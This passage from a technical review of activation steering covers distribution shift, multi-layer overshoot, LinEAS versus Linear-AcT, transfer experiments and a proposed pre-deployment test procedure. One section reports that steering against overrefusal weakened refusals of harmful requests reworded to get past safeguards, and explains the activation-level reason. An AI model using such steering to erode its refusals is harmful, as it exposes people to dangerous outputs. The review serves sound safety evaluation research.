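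If a vector works only at many times its natural size, the parallelogram argument from earlier sections does not explain why it works. That argument predicts where the edited activation will land relative to natural ones, but an edit this large does not land near its natural target. Closely matched means and covariances are then poor evidence that the intervention will keep working on new prompts.

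### What two settings can establish

Two counterexamples show that steering can succeed without recreating the natural activation at the edited layer, but they don't show how often this happens. Shih and colleagues chose one task, layer and strength for each model because steering worked well with that combination, so the difference between Qwen and Llama may come from any of these choices.

The transplant may also have failed because Shih and colleagues edited the model at too early a layer. The attention heads that supplied the function vectors lie in later layers. At the edited layers, the model may not yet have moved much information about the task to the last token, which would explain both why the natural change was small and why transplanting it had little effect. A transplant after those heads might work much better.

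The transplant changed activations only at the last token. Later layers could still attend to the shuffled examples at earlier tokens, and the model might represent the task there or across several positions. The reference avoids this problem only because it also replaces the activation after the final layer, which determines the model's prediction of the first answer token.

The ratios of 77 and 26 compare the vector with the difference between two versions of the same prompt, which could be much smaller than the ordinary variation between prompts. Shih and colleagues did not estimate that variation, so the ratios do not prove that the steered activations lie outside the natural range.

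### Statistics from one token, edits at every token

An intervention can also create its own distribution shift. Singh and colleagues suspected that this weakened their toxicity results, because they fitted the maps at the last token of each comment but edited every token that GPT-2 wrote. The last token is often a punctuation mark that follows a whole sentence, while most edited tokens come mid-sentence. If the mean activations of toxic and non-toxic text shift differently between these positions, a vector fitted at the last token will be wrong for mid-sentence tokens, as it is when two classes shift differently between prompt formats.

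A test by Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues complicates this explanation. They fitted Linear-AcT, their coordinate-by-coordinate map, to Gemma2-2B using either the last token or the average over all tokens. The share of toxic continuations fell from 4.2 percent without an edit to 0.5 percent with last-token statistics and 0.7 percent with averages, so fitting on the last token did not weaken the effect. But it did more damage to general ability. The score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 53.1 to 48.5 with last-token statistics and to 51.9 with averages. Singh and colleagues used a different model and edited different layers, so their explanation could still be right for GPT-2.

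Fitting a map to sentence averages and applying it to individual tokens can also cause a mismatch, because averages vary less than tokens. Suppose that in one coordinate, sentence averages have variance 1 for toxic text and 4 for non-toxic text, and that individual tokens vary around their sentence's average with variance 9 in both. A map fitted to averages over long sentences doubles the spread. It therefore raises the variance of individual toxic tokens from 10 to 40, although non-toxic tokens have a variance of only 13. A translation avoids this problem because averaging does not change the difference in means, provided that every token counts equally.

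Shih and colleagues found a related mismatch in the Q8 task. Function vectors computed from prompts with worked examples transferred poorly to sequences of written states, so they recomputed the vectors from activations at the phase tokens in those sequences.

Generation adds another distribution shift because each token the edited model writes becomes part of the input for the next. If the edit is in a middle layer, the layers after it also use the edited activations of earlier tokens when processing later ones. By the twentieth token, the model has a context that no fitting prompt contained. A builder can check for this shift by recording activations while the edited model generates text and comparing their statistics with those of the fitting data.

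### Edits at several layers

Maps fitted separately at different layers can overshoot, because each edit changes what the later layers receive. Suppose the network passes a coordinate unchanged from layer 1 to layer 2, and its mean at both layers is 0 for toxic activations and 3 for non-toxic ones. A translation fitted separately at each layer adds 3. Applying both moves the toxic mean to 6, as far from the non-toxic mean as it was at the start.

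Accumulated overshoot of this kind may explain results that Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues report for difference-in-means vectors. In Gemma2-2B, adding a vector at the middle layer alone did not reduce toxicity. Adding one at every layer reduced toxic continuations from 4.0 to 0.8 percent, but MMLU accuracy fell from 53.0 to 26.9 percent, close to the 25 percent expected from guessing. In DeepSeek-7B, perplexity on Wikipedia text rose from 8.5 to over 1,000.

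Rodríguez, Blaas and colleagues tested the simpler remedy, fitting the maps in order with the earlier edits switched on, against fitting every map on the unedited model. Fitting in order gave lower toxicity in 11 of 12 comparisons on Gemma2-2B and Llama3-8B, but the gains were small, and none of the differences exceeded the variation between runs. For example, when they edited Gemma's attention layers with Linear-AcT, 0.90 percent of continuations were toxic with maps fitted in order, compared with 0.97 percent with maps fitted on the unedited model.

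The paper's definition also sends the non-toxic prompts through the earlier maps, which may limit the gain. In the example, the edit at layer 1 then raises the toxic mean from 0 to 3 and the non-toxic mean from 3 to 6. The map for layer 2 still adds 3, so the toxic mean ends at 6 as before. The rule that leaves values outside the fitting range unedited may reduce this overshoot.

### Training all the maps together

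LinEAS, the method of Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues, uses the same kind of map as Linear-AcT, with a scale and a shift for each coordinate, but trains the maps for all layers jointly:

1. Run the unedited model on non-toxic sentences and store the activations at every layer to be edited.
2. Run the model on toxic sentences with all the current maps switched on.
3. For each coordinate at each layer, sort the edited toxic values and the stored non-toxic values, and compute the average squared difference between values of the same rank.
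4. Add up these differences, and use gradient descent through the frozen model to adjust all the maps at once. Repeat from step 2.

In the two-layer example, with shifts v₁ and v₂, the loss is (v₁ − 3)² + (v₁ + v₂ − 3)². It is zero only when v₁ = 3 and v₂ = 0, so joint training removes the overshoot. The non-toxic target also stays fixed because it comes from the unedited model.

Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues compared the methods using 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences. The table gives the percentage of toxic continuations on prompts designed to provoke toxicity. In each comparison, both methods edit the outputs of the same layers, either normalization or attention.

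| Model | No edit | Linear-AcT, normalization | LinEAS, normalization | Linear-AcT, attention | LinEAS, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 13.4 | 7.3 | 4.0 | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 18.6 | 24.3 | 12.1 | 11.1 | 8.5 |
| Qwen-1.5B | 23.1 | 25.5 | 12.7 | 13.9 | 12.0 |
| Qwen-7B | 25.2 | 20.6 | 15.4 | 16.0 | 13.6 |

LinEAS was better in seven of the eight comparisons. Its advantage was largest at the normalization layers, where Linear-AcT made two of the models more toxic than before and LinEAS preserved MMLU scores better on all four. LinEAS took longer to fit, at 564 seconds instead of 16. An optional penalty pushes most scales to 1 and most shifts to 0. With this penalty, LinEAS kept its effect on toxicity on Qwen-7B while editing only about 1 percent of the coordinates.

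Most of the advantage disappears with more data. With 1,024 sentences per class and each method applied at its preferred layers, LinEAS was clearly better than Linear-AcT on Gemma (3.5 versus 6.1 percent) but slightly worse on the other three models. These results do not support the paper's description of LinEAS as far ahead of all other methods in this test.

LinEAS still optimizes the statistics of activations, not the output. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues also fine-tuned each of the four models by reinforcement learning on the same 32 toxic and 32 non-toxic sentences, using a toxicity classifier for the reward. This took ten times as long as LinEAS and gave lower toxicity on the same prompts for every model, between 3.5 and 7.9 percent. The comparison favors fine-tuning because the classifier that supplied the reward also scored the test.

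Joint training helped most when two interventions ran together, which is another case of one edit changing another's inputs. Rodríguez, Klein and colleagues trained separate maps for concepts such as "fishing" and "elephant", then applied them in pairs as Gemma2-2B continued the words "Once upon a time". With a single map, the concept appeared in 82 percent of continuations for Linear-AcT and 73 percent for LinEAS. With two maps, each concept appeared in about 17 percent of continuations for Linear-AcT and 52 percent for LinEAS. Both concepts appeared in the same continuation 1.3 percent of the time for Linear-AcT and 19 percent for LinEAS, compared with 17 percent when the prompt asked for both.

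*Steering by Influence* (Dixon, Roberts and Quinzan, 2026) independently compared Linear-AcT and LinEAS on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-3B, and neither method was better on every test. On Llama, a language model judged 26.8 percent of continuations toxic without steering, 25.7 percent with Linear-AcT and 10.1 percent with LinEAS. LinEAS also preserved Llama's MMLU score better. On Gemma, the two methods reduced toxicity about equally. On TruthfulQA, Linear-AcT did better on both models at raising the share of questions where the model's most likely answer was correct. On Gemma, that share rose from 20.9 percent to 25.6 percent with Linear-AcT and to 21.4 percent with LinEAS. Joint training is therefore worth trying when an intervention edits many layers or has few fitting prompts, but it isn't a general replacement for fitting the maps in order.

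LinEAS also causes a shift that it does not correct. Its loss measures the maps' effect on toxic prompts, but the maps are always applied, so they edit non-toxic prompts too. In the two-layer example, this would move the mean of the non-toxic activations from 3 to 6. *Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) addresses this by training a small classifier at each layer, together with the maps, to set the strength of the edit. With the LinEAS loss alone, the learned strength was close to 1 for every activation, because the loss did not reward leaving an activation unchanged. The method therefore adds a penalty for changing activations that should stay the same.

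## How well steering transfers to new prompts in experiments

Researchers measure transfer by fitting a steering vector on one set of prompts, applying it to another set, and recording what the model does. Most of these experiments use difference-in-means vectors and open models with at most 14 billion parameters, far smaller than today's leading models.

### Changes to the system or user prompt

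In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) introduced a setup that much of the later work reuses. They took 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, each about one behavior, such as preferring a small reward now to a larger one later. For each question used to fit a vector, they recorded the activation at the answer token twice, once with the answer that shows the behavior and once with the other answer. They computed difference-in-means vectors from these activations for two older models, Llama-2-7B-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-Chat.

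The experiments measured success with logits, the scores a model gives to possible next tokens before converting them to probabilities. They applied each vector at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and recorded the logit of the intended answer minus that of the other answer. Steerability is the slope of the average of this difference plotted against strength. With a steerability of 2, raising the strength by 1 multiplies the typical odds of the behavior by e², or about 7.4.

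The effect varied widely even on new questions from the same set. For several behaviors, the vector worked in the wrong direction on almost half the questions. Some of the variation depended on whether the intended answer was labeled A or B, or was "Yes" or "No", although Tan and colleagues had balanced these labels in the fitting data. Balancing keeps a preference for one label out of the vector, but the later layers may still respond more strongly to the vector under one label than the other.

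Tan and colleagues then added text encouraging or discouraging the behavior, either in the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) or in the user's message. For example, they fitted a vector on the plain questions and applied it to prompts in which the user discouraged the behavior. Across behaviors, the rank correlation between steerability on familiar prompts and on changed prompts was 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen.

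Success on familiar prompts therefore helps predict which behaviors will still respond after such a change. It is less useful for predicting how strongly they will respond, because a rank correlation would stay at 1 even if every behavior lost half its steerability. Steerability did fall on average, especially for Qwen, and some behaviors transferred badly.

They also divided the steerability of the transferred vector by that of a vector fitted in the new setting, which corrects for settings where any vector would work poorly. This ratio tended to be lower when the unsteered model behaved more differently in the two settings, with correlations of −0.26 for Llama and −0.46 for Qwen. They point out that this is a problem because people usually want steering to produce behavior the model does not normally show.

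The ratio depends on the vectors' lengths as well as their directions. If the vector fitted in the new setting pointed the same way but were twice as long, the ratio would be 0.5, and doubling the strength would fix the problem.

Tan and colleagues describe the change as a covariate shift, which is reasonable for the prompts. Every fitting question appears with both answers, so the class proportions cannot change, which rules out label shift. But the added text may move the activations of the two classes by different amounts, which is a conditional shift. The steering scores alone do not show how much of the loss this conditional shift caused.

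### How many prompts a vector needs

In *Patterns and Mechanisms of Contrastive Activation Engineering*, Hao, Panda and colleagues (2025) repeated the multiple-choice test on Llama 3 8B and 70B with different numbers of fitting examples. The benefit of adding examples leveled off at around 80 to 100.

Steering vectors made from very small samples also damaged general ability. With a single example, the MMLU score fell by 31 percent on the 8B model and 60 percent on the 70B model. With 89 examples, it rose by 4 percent on the 8B model and fell by 8 percent on the 70B model. Hao and colleagues conclude that larger models resist damage from steering better. Their coherence ratings support this conclusion, but the MMLU scores are evidence against it.

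Braun reached a similar sample size by comparing vectors directly. For most of the 36 behaviors in the thesis, a vector from 100 pairs of examples had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with a vector from 500 pairs.

A simple calculation shows why this is plausible. Suppose the activation difference for a single pair typically has a cosine similarity of ρ with the true mean difference, and the pairs deviate from that mean independently. The average of n pairs then has a cosine similarity of about

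1 / √(1 + (1 − ρ²) / (nρ²))

with the true mean difference. If ρ is 0.2, ten pairs give 0.54 and 100 pairs give 0.90. If ρ is 0.5, ten pairs already give 0.88. A few hundred prompts are therefore enough for most difference-in-means vectors, whereas a covariance may need thousands. But more prompts of the same kind do not help when the deployment mean difference points elsewhere.

### Predicting which behaviors respond

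In Braun's tests on new questions from the fitting distribution, steering made the intended answer less likely about a third of the time, with a range of 3 to 50 percent across behaviors. Agreement among the individual differences predicted which behaviors would respond well, and the separation of the two classes along the steering vector did so too. Braun measured this separation as the distance between the class means divided by the typical standard deviation within a class. It is 3/√2.5, or about 1.9, in the earlier example with means at (0, 0) and (3, 0) and variances of 1 and 4 along the vector.

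Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, tested a related statistic on six newer models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families. For a steering vector v and class covariances S and T, their signal-to-noise ratio is

‖v‖² / (tr(S) + tr(T)).

In the same example, this is 9/(5 + 5) = 0.9. Unlike Braun's measure, it counts variation in every direction, not just along the vector.

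They computed the ratio on half of the questions in each of 38 datasets, covering personas, truthfulness and safety, and measured steerability on the other half. Across all combinations of dataset and layer, the correlation between the ratio and steerability ranged from 0.69 to 0.82, depending on the model. Agreement among the individual differences predicted steerability almost as well, with correlations of 0.63 to 0.82. More elaborate geometric measures did worse, and the number of dimensions the differences occupy predicted little.

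A synthetic experiment by Bhattarai and Alhanai suggests a reason. They built artificial activations from a known concept direction and many other features. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference in means matched the concept direction, so a high ratio may indicate that the vector has captured the concept without much interference.

Some of the correlation in real models could be an artifact, because Bhattarai and Alhanai measured steerability as the slope per multiple of the vector. A longer vector makes a larger edit at the same strength, so it can increase both the slope and the ratio. They also caution that their results are correlations and come only from multiple-choice questions.

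The experiment included no distribution shift, because the fitting and test questions came from the same datasets. The relationship held after controlling for differences between datasets, which supports using the ratio to choose a layer. But the results on negated sentences showed that the layer with the best separation may not be the one that transfers best.

In Braun's comparison of seven kinds of fitting prompt, adding instructions, with or without worked examples, made the individual differences agree much better, and for some prompt types ten pairs were enough for a stable vector. But these vectors steered no better than the others. Although agreement predicts which behaviors respond to steering, choosing prompts that increase agreement may not improve steering.

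The same comparison gives some evidence that steering can transfer across prompt formats. Vectors from all seven kinds of fitting prompt raised the intended answer's logit on average, even though the test prompts were all plain questions and six of the seven kinds contained instructions, worked examples or both. But vectors with similar average effects often worked on different questions. For some pairs of prompt types, the vectors' effects on individual questions were negatively correlated.

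### Realistic questions and writing tasks

Hao and colleagues found that their multiple-choice vectors transferred much worse to more realistic prompts. They wrote 540 questions about nine target behaviors. Half asked the model to choose between two options, such as following human instructions or doing what it thought best, and half were open-ended. Llama 3 70B rated each answer for the target behavior and for coherence, and the score was the product of the two ratings.

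On average across the behaviors, steering had no clear effect on either model. There may have been a weak trend in the intended direction at small strengths, but the answers became incoherent at larger ones.

Two important differences between the experiments may explain why Tan and colleagues, by contrast, found fairly good transfer. Tan and colleagues kept the original questions and only added text around them, while Hao and colleagues changed the questions, the answer format and the scoring at the same time. Logits can also show a small push toward a behavior that a rater would miss if the model still wrote the same answer. Hao and colleagues' design cannot separate these causes or identify the kind of shift. The average may also hide a few behaviors that did transfer, because the effect on the original questions varied greatly between behaviors.

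Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, found that steering vectors for writing style transferred unevenly to new prompts. They fitted vectors for 36 traits, such as a formal tone, rhetorical questions or the style of a tweet, using short general questions, such as how to improve at public speaking. They tuned the layer and strength for each vector on questions of the same kind, then used the vectors in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B to write 125 summaries and 100 emails.

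Many traits weakened in the new tasks, more so in summaries than in emails. Second-person narration and organizing text under headers transferred poorly in both models. The tweet style became much stronger in both models, although it had been among the least steerable traits on the fitting questions.

The experimental design makes these changes hard to interpret. GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers to the fitting questions from 0 to 100, while GPT-4o scored the summaries and emails from −2 to 2 under different instructions. The transfer gap is the difference between the two steered scores and doesn't correct for how the unsteered model writes in each task. A model that naturally writes short summaries might therefore seem to transfer the tweet style well even if the vector had little effect. Subbiah and colleagues acknowledge that performance depends on the judge as well as the task. They also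 kept the steering strength tuned on the general questions, so a different strength might restore some of the lost effect.

### Changing one factor at a time

*On the Generalization of Steering Vectors for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) examines vectors meant to make a model acknowledge, in its written reasoning, a cue in the prompt that may have influenced its answer. Two of its tests are easier to interpret because each changed only one factor. One changed the type of cue but kept the question dataset, and the other changed the dataset but kept the cue. Vectors fitted on every dataset in the second test also worked on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions.

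The similarity of these vectors' directions did not reliably predict transfer. In Gemma-3 12B, three of the four vectors for different cues pointed in similar directions, with cosine similarities of 0.49 to 0.82. But one dataset's vector transferred well without resembling the vectors from the other datasets. In Qwen-3.5 9B, vectors from different datasets were moderately similar, but steering had no effect. The experimental design separates a change of cue from a change of dataset, but a new dataset can change both the mix of topics and how the model represents the concept.

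*Beyond Owls* (2026) includes a test that comes close to a pure conditional shift. The model received integers and had to predict numerical answers. The researchers optimized the steering vector by gradient descent on 48,000 examples, rather than using a difference in means, and added it at the last token of the prompt. It worked on new integers from the same distribution but failed when the test prompts spelled out the same integers as English words.

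Both versions used the same numbers and had the same correct answers, so a change in the mix of inputs or classes cannot explain the failure. A model trained on the task also did worse on the spelled-out numbers, but it did better than the vector and kept some predictive ability. Since 48,000 examples did not prevent the failure, collecting more of the same prompts was unlikely to help.

A steering vector can also transfer well when it is optimized on very little data. *One-shot Optimized Steering Vector for Hallucination Mitigation for VLMs* (2026) describes a vector for models that take both images and text, optimized on a single example. Adding this vector to the activations of all image tokens at one layer consistently reduced hallucinations on inputs not used in the optimization.

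This success comes from optimizing the vector for its effect on the model's output, not from matching means or covariances, since one example provides no useful estimate of either. Hao and colleagues also tried using the activation difference from one pair of contrasting descriptions, but this did not work even on their multiple-choice questions. An algorithm chose the single example by searching a large dataset for an input on which the model was uncertain, so the method still needs many prompts to choose from. Success on unseen inputs also doesn't show what would happen after a particular kind of shift.

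Steering has also transferred between robot tasks. In *DiMaS* (2026), steering by distribution matching changed how a vision-language-action model, which turns images and instructions into robot movements, carried out simulated tasks. The effect persisted in tests ranging from new starting positions for a familiar task to a separate collection of tasks. These tests do not isolate one kind of shift, because a new collection can differ from the fitting tasks in several ways at once.

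### Twenty-turn conversations

Xenos and colleagues tested whether steering lasts through a conversation, comparing Contrastive Covariance Steering, their filter for removing confounds, with other methods. They used Qwen3-8B and five AxBench concepts, chose the settings on the first turn, and kept the same edit for 20 turns. The follow-up requests referred back to earlier replies without naming a subject, so the model had to use the conversation.

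The table gives the share of replies that a language model judged both fluent and on the intended concept.

| Method | First reply | Twentieth reply |
|---|---|---|
| Contrastive Covariance Steering | 93% | 80% |
| Instruction in the system prompt | 91% | 71% |
| Linear-AcT | 52% | 37% |
| Difference in means | 36% | 10% |

Contrastive Covariance Steering did better than the system prompt by the end, although the two started out almost equal. Its expression of the concept, considered alone, rose slightly from 95 to 98 percent, so the decline in the table came from worse fluency. Difference-in-means steering often got stuck in repetition.

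This is the best evidence here that a simple fixed vector can keep working far from its fitting prompts. By the twentieth turn, the model's context was a long conversation that included nineteen of its own steered replies. But the test covers only five concepts and one model. It also changes the length, subject and style of the context together, so it doesn't show which change harmed the weaker methods. Those methods already had low success rates on the first reply, so some of their vectors may have been poor from the start.

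### Matching more than the mean

In their main experiment, Xenos and colleagues also compare difference-in-means steering with Linear-AcT, which matches the spread of each coordinate as well as its mean. For the personality test, they fitted the interventions on one dataset and tested them on prompts from another. For the emotion test, they used neutral writing tasks, such as a short story about grocery shopping.

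Scores range from 0 to 100 and measure how strongly the replies show the trait or emotion, at the best setting that keeps fluency and relevance to the prompt above 85 percent.

| Model | Test | No steering | Difference in means | Linear-AcT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Personality | 66.9 | 75.2 | 82.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Emotion | 16.5 | 58.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | Personality | 67.7 | 77.2 | 81.6 |
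| Qwen3-8B | Emotion | 19.7 | 61.9 | 50.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Personality | 60.7 | 77.2 | 76.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | Emotion | 23.2 | 78.9 | 51.6 |

Linear-AcT was clearly better on personality for two models and much worse on emotion for all three. On AxBench, which scores from 0 to 2, it scored 0.58 compared with 0.41 on Qwen and tied at 0.48 on Gemma. On TruthfulQA, it was slightly worse on Gemma, at 81.6 compared with 84.8. Matching more than the mean has no consistent advantage in these results.

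The comparison does not isolate the effect of matching the spread, because Linear-AcT edits several layers while the difference-in-means vector edits one. Activation Transport had no advantage in the single-layer test by Jin and colleagues, so some of Linear-AcT's lead on Qwen may come from the extra layers. Linear-AcT also ignores correlations between coordinates, so the comparison does not test full covariance matching.

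Xenos and colleagues chose each method's steering strength by cross-validation on the evaluation prompts. This allows a fair comparison between methods, but it relies on information about the new prompts that a builder would not have before launch. The scores therefore mainly show whether an intervention can still work after retuning, not whether its original settings transfer.

None of the studies reported here compares mean matching with full covariance matching under a controlled shift. The closest is the fact-editing test by Scialanga and colleagues, where covariance matching helped greatly on paraphrases but had mixed results on questions that combined facts. Those questions require extra reasoning as well as new wording, so they do not isolate the effect of a shift in the activations. The formulas imply that covariance matching is more sensitive to shifts, but we can't tell from these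 experiments whether that outweighs its better fit in practice.

*Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) keeps the steering strength chosen on English prompts and measures how much of the effect remains in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish, comparing the steered and unsteered models in each language. Testing both a constant shift of the activations and a map that matches their means and covariances on the same requests in each language would come close to the missing comparison between the two methods.

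### Refusals under shifted inputs

An intervention can have its intended effect on new prompts and still cause harm on them. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) studied overrefusal, in which a model refuses harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They fitted five kinds of steering on 256 examples and tested them on four models with up to 8 billion parameters.

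They tried to protect legitimate refusals by including refusals of harmful requests in the fitting data as examples of desired behavior. They also chose the steering strength to increase answers to harmless requests without increasing answers to harmful ones.

The table gives the results for difference-in-means steering before and after the edit. The first two columns of results give the share of harmless requests the model answered, on the dataset used for fitting and on a different dataset. The last two give a safety score for replies to harmful requests, based on an automatic classifier. The shifted inputs are versions of harmful requests designed to get past the model's refusals.

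| Model | Harmless, familiar dataset | Harmless, new dataset | Harmful, ordinary | Harmful, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84% → 92% | 43% → 58% | 97% → 93% | 55% → 27% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% → 94% | 52% → 86% | 88% → 86% | 60% → 44% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 68% → 100% | 64% → 95% | 95% → 87% | 92% → 77% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 63% → 81% | 35% → 54% | 92% → 96% | 60% → 44% |

The intended effect transferred well to the new dataset. Fluency and scores on general knowledge and mathematics mostly held up, and safety on ordinary harmful requests fell significantly only for Llama-3.2-3B. On shifted inputs, however, safety fell by about 15 to 28 points. It fell in all 20 combinations of model and steering method, although some drops were small.

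Goyal and Daumé's analysis of Qwen's activations suggests an explanation. The activations of shifted harmful requests lay much closer to those of harmless requests, so steering toward answering could more easily move them across the model's refusal boundary. For example, suppose the model refuses whenever one coordinate is above 2, and steering lowers that coordinate by 1.5. The model still refuses an ordinary harmful request that moves from 5 to 3.5, but it answers a shifted request that moves from 3 to 1.5.

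The usual way of choosing the steering strength can make this worse. If a builder picks the highest strength that works on ordinary harmful requests, there may be no margin for error on shifted requests.

This design separates the kinds of shift better than most. The requests are harmful in both conditions, so a change in the proportion of harmful requests cannot explain the result. The model's representation of harmful requests changes, which is a conditional shift. The unsteered model received the same shifted inputs, so the drop in the table is the additional harm from steering.

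Goyal and Daumé found a similar pattern when they steered models to rely on information in the prompt over what they had learned in training. The models still answered accurately when the prompt contained no additional information, but irrelevant or misleading information became more likely to distract them.

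## How to test an intervention before deployment

The procedure below combines ordinary statistics with checks that researchers have mostly used separately. It is not a published standard. A few hundred labeled prompts are enough for a first pass.

1. Name the deployment strata, such as languages, formats and conversation lengths.
2. Measure each stratum's share of the deployment prompts.
3. Collect a small labeled sample of deployment prompts.
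4. Within each stratum, compare the mean and covariance of each concept class with those from fitting.
5. Apply the intervention with all its settings frozen.
6. Score the behavior against the unsteered model and against the same model with a written instruction.
7. Check related behaviors that should not change.
8. Decide whether to deploy, repair or abandon the intervention.
9. Monitor it in use.

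### Why the test needs labels

Labeling is the most expensive step, but comparing unlabeled activations can't replace it without further assumptions, because two distributions can match perfectly and still have opposite labels. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Labeled fitting data and unlabeled deployment data determine a classifier's accuracy in deployment only if we assume enough about the shift to determine how the new inputs relate to their labels.

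Suppose a monitor flags 60 percent of the requests that a model refuses and none of those it answers. The model refuses half of the requests used for fitting, so the monitor flags 30 percent of them. In deployment, it flags 48 percent. If this is label shift, the monitor still flags 60 percent of refusals, so the model now refuses 80 percent of requests, and the monitor misses refusals amounting to 32 percent of all requests. If instead the model refuses flagged and unflagged requests at the same rates as before, two in seven unflagged requests are refusals, and the missed refusals are about 15 percent of all requests. The unlabeled data are the same in both cases, so they can't be used to tell which one is true.

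After LEACE, a linear probe scores at chance on the fitting data by construction, so that score is not evidence about new data. Estimation error can leave a difference between the class means on new data, as He and colleagues show. When the original signal is strong, the square of this difference scales with the number of coordinates divided by the number of fitting prompts. A probe trained and tested on separate new prompts is better evidence, but it can still miss nonlinear information or a concept that remains detectable within a stratum.

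### Strata and the labeled sample

Good strata can be identified by a simple rule and plausibly change the activations. Examples are language, length, chat template and the number of earlier turns. Their shares are easy to measure because the rule can sort thousands of logged prompts without labels. Before launch, the builder can estimate the shares from a pilot or a similar product, and calculate the result for several plausible mixes.

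The labeled sample should include every important stratum. A random sample of 200 prompts contains about four from a stratum that makes up 2 percent of use. If that stratum is safety-critical, the builder should sample it separately and weight its results by its true share of use.

*Who experiences large model decay and why?* (Singh, Xia and colleagues, 2025) gives a hypothetical example of a hospital model whose accuracy falls only from 85 to 83 percent at a second hospital. This small overall drop could hide a harmful one in a particular group of patients. The paper's method searches for such groups, but an expert must first choose the smallest group and the smallest drop worth acting on, because people learn to ignore alarms when they are alerted to trivial changes.

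The builder should keep all prompts from one user or one conversation on the same side of the data split. Otherwise, near-copies of the fitting prompts end up in the test set. He et al. likewise kept all images of one patient on the same side of each split.

### Comparing the classes

As before, d and d' are the shifts of the starting and desired classes. The miss is d − d' for a translation and Wd − d' for an affine map with matrix W. To estimate d', the builder can write replies that show the desired behavior on deployment prompts, or generate them with an instruction. The builder then runs the unsteered model on them without the instruction and records its activations. This works only for interventions fitted on activations recorded in the same way.

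Sampling noise can look like a large shift. If each of Gemma's 2,560 coordinates has variance 1, the means of two samples of 100 prompts each will typically be about 7.2 apart even when both samples come from the same distribution. Along one direction chosen in advance, such as the steering vector, the typical difference is only 0.14. To test whether the full distance reflects a real shift, the builder can shuffle the "fitting" and "deployment" labels among prompts of the same class, recompute the distance many times, and check whether the original distance is larger than almost all of the shuffled ones.

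A few hundred prompts are too few to compare full covariances, so it is more practical to compare variances along the steering vector, the probe's direction and a few directions of greatest variance. The signal-to-noise ratio of Bhattarai and Alhanai also takes little compute and can serve as another screen in each stratum.

These comparisons help explain a failure, but they can't replace a test of the output.

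### Frozen settings and baselines

The frozen settings include the vector or map, the layer, the token positions, the strength and any rule that selects which activations to edit. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (Ding, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses the strength once on separate calibration data, then applies pass-or-fail tests of control of the behavior, general ability, and control under altered prompts. It also sets the passing scores in advance on separate data. But its rule picks the strength with the best control before checking general ability, so it may reject a method that would have passed at a lower strength.

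The builder should run the unsteered model under every test condition. On one dataset, difference-in-means steering raised Ding and colleagues' control score for Llama-2-7B-Chat from 0.59 to 0.78. With a role-playing prompt added, the steered score was 0.67. One also needs the unsteered score with that prompt to know how much of the gain survived.

A written instruction is the other essential baseline because it is easy to test and often works better than the intervention. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* compares 23 methods, including prompting and fine-tuning, on two Gemma-2 models. No steering method expressed the intended concept more strongly than the best prompting method without also causing more side effects overall.

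The table shows the smaller model's results relative to the same model without an intervention. A language model scored expression of the concept and relevance to the request from 0 to 2. LoRA fine-tunes a model by training small added matrices.

| Method | Concept gain, English | Concept gain, four other languages | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, four other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
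| Written prompt | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| LoRA | 1.08 | 1.12 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 |

With difference-in-means steering, the loss of relevance more than doubled and the loss of fluency rose from 0.26 to 0.58. If only the concept had been measured, the steering would have appeared to transfer perfectly. Both models are from 2024, and newer models probably follow written instructions better, which would make written instructions a harder baseline to beat.

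Comparing a steering vector with random directions tests whether its effect is specific to that vector. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) steered Qwen3-14B away from sycophancy. They scaled every direction to change the model's output on neutral prompts by the same amount, because directions of equal length can disturb a model by very different amounts. The steering vector had a larger average effect than any of the 320 purely random directions.

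Luo and colleagues also built 320 directions from the real fitting pairs by randomly reversing the sign of each pair's difference. Four of these beat the real vector, so the real vector failed the strict test they had set beforehand. The failure is hard to interpret because many of the sign-flipped directions still resembled the real vector. A quarter had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with it, and all four that beat it were above 0.8. Purely random directions are therefore a useful minimum check, and anyone who uses sign-flipped directions should also report their similarities to the real vector.

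The scoring method also needs testing. Luo and colleagues' automatic judge reached a macro-F1 of only 0.56 against human ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. A builder should therefore have people label part of every stratum, since a judge that is reliable on short replies may not be on long ones.

### Splitting a drop in success

Suppose that in tests on held-out fitting prompts, steering succeeds on 90 percent of short chats and 50 percent of long transcripts. The fitting mix is 80 percent chats and 20 percent transcripts, so overall success is 82 percent. In deployment the mix is 30 percent chats and 70 percent transcripts. If nothing else changes, success should fall to 0.3 × 90 + 0.7 × 50 = 62 percent.

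The builder then labels 200 random deployment prompts and finds that the intervention succeeds on 90 of them, or 45 percent. The standard error is √(0.45 × 0.55 / 200), about 3.5 percentage points. The 17-point gap between 62 and 45 percent is almost five standard errors, so sampling error in the new sample is unlikely to explain it.

The old success rates are estimates too. If they came from 320 chats and 80 transcripts, the predicted 62 percent has a standard error of about 3.9 points, mostly because there were so few transcripts. This raises the standard error of the gap to about 5.3 points. The 17-point gap is still more than three times that, so success rates within the strata have almost certainly changed.

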